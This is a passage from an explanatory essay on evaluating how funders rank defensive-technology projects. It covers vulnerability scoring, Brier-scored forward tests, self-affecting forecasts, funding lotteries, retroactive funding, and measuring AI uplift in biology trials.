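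Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret, because the methods may partly measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Only five flaws made the top 100 in all four systems. But CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will exploit it within 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites a study of much larger databases that also found no clear correlation between the two. Estimating expected harm requires both severity and likelihood, so disagreement between CVSS and EPSS is no reason to reject either.

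Agreement between panels can also mislead when they share an assumption. Suppose two panels each have a 70 percent chance of correctly judging which of two projects is better. If their errors are independent, they are right about 84 percent of the time when they agree. If both rely on the same assumption and always agree, they are still right only 70 percent of the time.

Both superforecasters and virologists overestimated how much AI would help 153 novices in a laboratory trial, perhaps because they assumed that success on written tests would carry over to laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) registered the trial in advance and ran it without the investigators knowing who had AI. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on written questions in their own specialties. Consulting more panels that made the same assumption would only have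 made a funder more confident in the wrong answer.

### Designing a forward test

In a forward test, the funder publishes dated predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. The predictions need probabilities, because a ranking alone doesn't distinguish a near tie from an overwhelming favorite. For example, the funder might predict a 70 percent chance that, during 2028, hospitals using the patching tool will fix serious flaws faster than hospitals using the network monitor.

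The funder also has to specify how to measure the outcome and who will judge it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge. The judge should be independent of the funder and the grantees, and have a budget for collecting the data.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

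Here n is the number of predictions, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a funder gives the higher-ranked project a 90 percent chance of winning one comparison, 70 percent for a second and 60 percent for a third, and it wins only the first two. The score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.15.

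Three predictions provide very little evidence that a ranking method works. It takes about 40 independent comparisons to distinguish a method that is right 70 percent of the time from guessing, as in a test on past technologies. Ten projects form 45 pairs, but these aren't independent, since one project's surprising failure affects all nine pairs that include it.

Some funders already score their predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzed 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about their grants and found an average Brier score of 0.217. The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they considered 60 percent likely happened about 60 percent of the time. They did worse on resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Resolution matters most for ranking projects, because a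 funder who gives every project a 50 percent chance of success can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones to fund.

Staff usually judged their own predictions, which may have inflated the results. But they made most predictions in seconds or minutes, so more effort might improve the score. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports on 198 resolved forecasts out of 660. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they considered likely. They couldn't resolve some forecasts on time because they hadn't finished the analysis they needed.

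These predictions were mostly about milestones and other grant outcomes, not attacks. EPSS comes closer to a forward test of predicting harm because it publishes new probabilities every day. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20 percent of the exploited flaws they studied had ever received a probability above 50 percent before the US government listed them as exploited. They consider this a failure, but good forecasts could produce the same result. If 100 flaws each receive a probability of 10 percent and attackers exploit ten, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, although none was above 50 percent. A Brier score for every flaw EPSS rated, including those nobody exploited, would be a fairer test.

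### Rankings that change what they predict

A ranking that guides funding changes the outcome it predicts. The top project gets money and staff, which make it more likely to succeed, while the bottom one may never start. Attackers may also avoid the kinds of attack the funder has chosen to defend against.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem of self-defeating forecasts to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast can make it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the everyday example of traffic forecasts, since drivers may avoid a road if they expect a jam there.

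Suppose a funder publishes the chance p that ransomware will shut down a region's main hospital next year, and spends more on protection when p is higher. Suppose also that this spending makes the true chance 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 80 percent then leads to a true chance of 32 percent and looks badly wrong, even though it may have prevented a disaster. Only a forecast of 50 percent matches the chance it produces.

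In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that such self-consistent forecasts can exist. Perdomo shows that algorithms can find these forecasts efficiently, but that the forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if the funder spreads protection so that every region's risk ends up at 50 percent, a forecast of 50 percent for each is calibrated but useless for ranking them. The funder also may not want its forecasts to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it.

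Asking for forecasts both with and without funding helps, but the funder will see only one of the two outcomes. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, explain how experts could exploit this. Suppose an expert knows a lot about project B but little about project A. The expert could give A a falsely low forecast so that the funder chooses B, and then only the forecast for B would be tested.

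One remedy is to give every project some chance of selection. If a project with a 10 percent chance is selected, the judge can multiply the score for that forecast by ten. The expert then can't gain, on average, by influencing the choice. But the funder will sometimes have to back a project it expects to do worse, and scores vary widely when a project's chance is very small. Wang and Pfeiffer instead propose scoring experts on something the funder can observe whichever project it chooses. A funder of defensive technology could run a small red-team trial on every prototype and ask the experts to predict the results.

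### Waiting lists and early adopters

A funder who can't supply everyone at once can choose the first recipients by lottery and compare them with people still waiting. The Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination in stages between 1986 and 1990, partly to find out whether it would prevent liver cancer. That takes decades to learn, but researchers could show much sooner that vaccinated children were less likely to become carriers of the virus.

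The same design could work for hospital security, but harm data may be too sparse. Suppose a tool reduces the share of hospitals that cancel operations because of ransomware from 4 to 3 percent a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, a year-long trial would need about 5,300 hospitals with the tool and 5,300 without it, which together is more than the United States has. If the tool also cuts the share of hospitals with a serious flaw still open after a month from 50 to 30 percent, a trial could detect that with fewer than 100 hospitals in each group.

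Comparing adopters with non-adopters is easier but less reliable, because the two groups differ in other ways. Hospitals that install a new tool early probably have better security staff and might have had fewer break-ins without it. Cervone's *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* found that software projects gained developers after receiving money from Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, even compared with projects that had never received any. Optimism may have picked projects that were already growing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the money helped.

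### Drawing lots

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that choose at random among proposals above a quality threshold, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. It objects that a clearly stronger proposal can then lose to a weaker one. A funder can largely avoid this by choosing at random only among proposals that are nearly tied.

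The results so far are modest. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers who entered New Zealand's funding lottery. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the funding could have considerably raised or lowered their output. Applications to a British scheme rose by about 70 percent after it introduced a lottery, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it didn't yet know enough about the research the grants had produced.

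Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, explain why such trials are difficult. A call with 100 applications and a 10 percent success rate produces only ten awards to study, and important breakthroughs are rare and slow to appear. They stress that researchers must define the outcome measure in advance, so that they can't later choose whichever one makes the lottery look good.

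A lottery among near ties can show what funding achieves, but it hardly tests the ranking, because the projects have almost the same rank. To test the ranking, the funder also has to support some lower-ranked projects. Wang describes a case where this happened by accident. American stimulus money allowed the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 grants that would otherwise have missed the cutoff. Researchers found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between these and 458 grants that had met it.

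Wang's own study is more favorable to scoring. He took 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected and asked which ones a funder with a few extra places should rescue. Choosing by average reviewer score beat a lottery by 6.6 to 10.7 citation percentile points, depending on the number of places. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a lottery. Finished papers are easier to judge than prototypes, citations don't measure harm prevented, and Wang could verify citations for only 70 percent of the papers. Still, the result is a good reason not to replace scores with a lottery just because reviewers disagree.

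### Paying afterward

Retroactive funding rewards projects after they have shown results, so evaluators don't have to predict whether a technology will work. They still have to estimate what would have happened without it, and experience suggests this is hard. According to *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Optimism's largest rounds turned into popularity contests, and the programme struggled to measure its own success. Optimism reports that in the third round, the top fifth of projects by fee revenue received only 5 percent of the rewards. That is a poor result if the aim was to reward use of the network, but many voters apparently wanted to support Ethereum in general.

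*Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* notes that a retroactive fund can reward but not penalize. This is a problem for defensive technology because a tool that helped attackers would at worst earn nothing. Owocki (2026) adds in *Retroactive Funding* that established projects have an advantage and that developers need money before the reward arrives. A funder could pay for prototypes first and add a bonus later, using the bonus decisions to check its original ranking.

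### When the attack may never come

For rare catastrophes, even a Brier score is almost useless. After a year without a large human-caused epidemic, an expert who had put the chance at 0.3 percent would score 0.000009, and one who had said 1.5 percent would score 0.000225. Both are close to the perfect score of zero.

The funder has to use intermediate measures instead. For DNA screening, testers could place harmless orders that should trigger it and count how many sellers notice. Some schools could install air filters before others, and researchers could compare absences from ordinary colds and flu. A filter that had little effect on those absences would need strong independent evidence before anyone relied on it in a pandemic.

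The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. The laboratory trial found no significant difference, but only about four people with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Someone planning a biological attack would probably need both computer and laboratory skills, so a funder should measure both and repeat the tests as models improve.

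Experts also have to judge how strongly an intermediate measure is connected to harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that cut novices' success rate from 25 to 5 percent might cut the risk by only a little more than half. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so the funder should report it separately from the trial result.

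### When to abandon a method

The funder should decide what would count as failure before seeing the results. Reasonable grounds for giving up a method include these:

- The same panel, with no new information, reproduces its earlier order little better than chance.
- Over at least 40 independent comparisons, the method's Brier score is no better than that of a simple rule, such as always predicting that the cheaper project will protect more people per dollar.
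- Lower-ranked projects, chosen at random, do as well as higher-ranked ones, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference worth paying for. New Zealand's lottery would have been too small.
- The order changes whenever the funder replaces one intermediate measure with another that is equally plausible.

If independent panels agree about weak proposals but not about good ones, the funder can still use the method to screen out weak proposals. A single failure by a top-ranked project isn't a reason to abandon the method, because projects that the funder gives a 70 percent chance of beating their rivals should lose about three times in ten.
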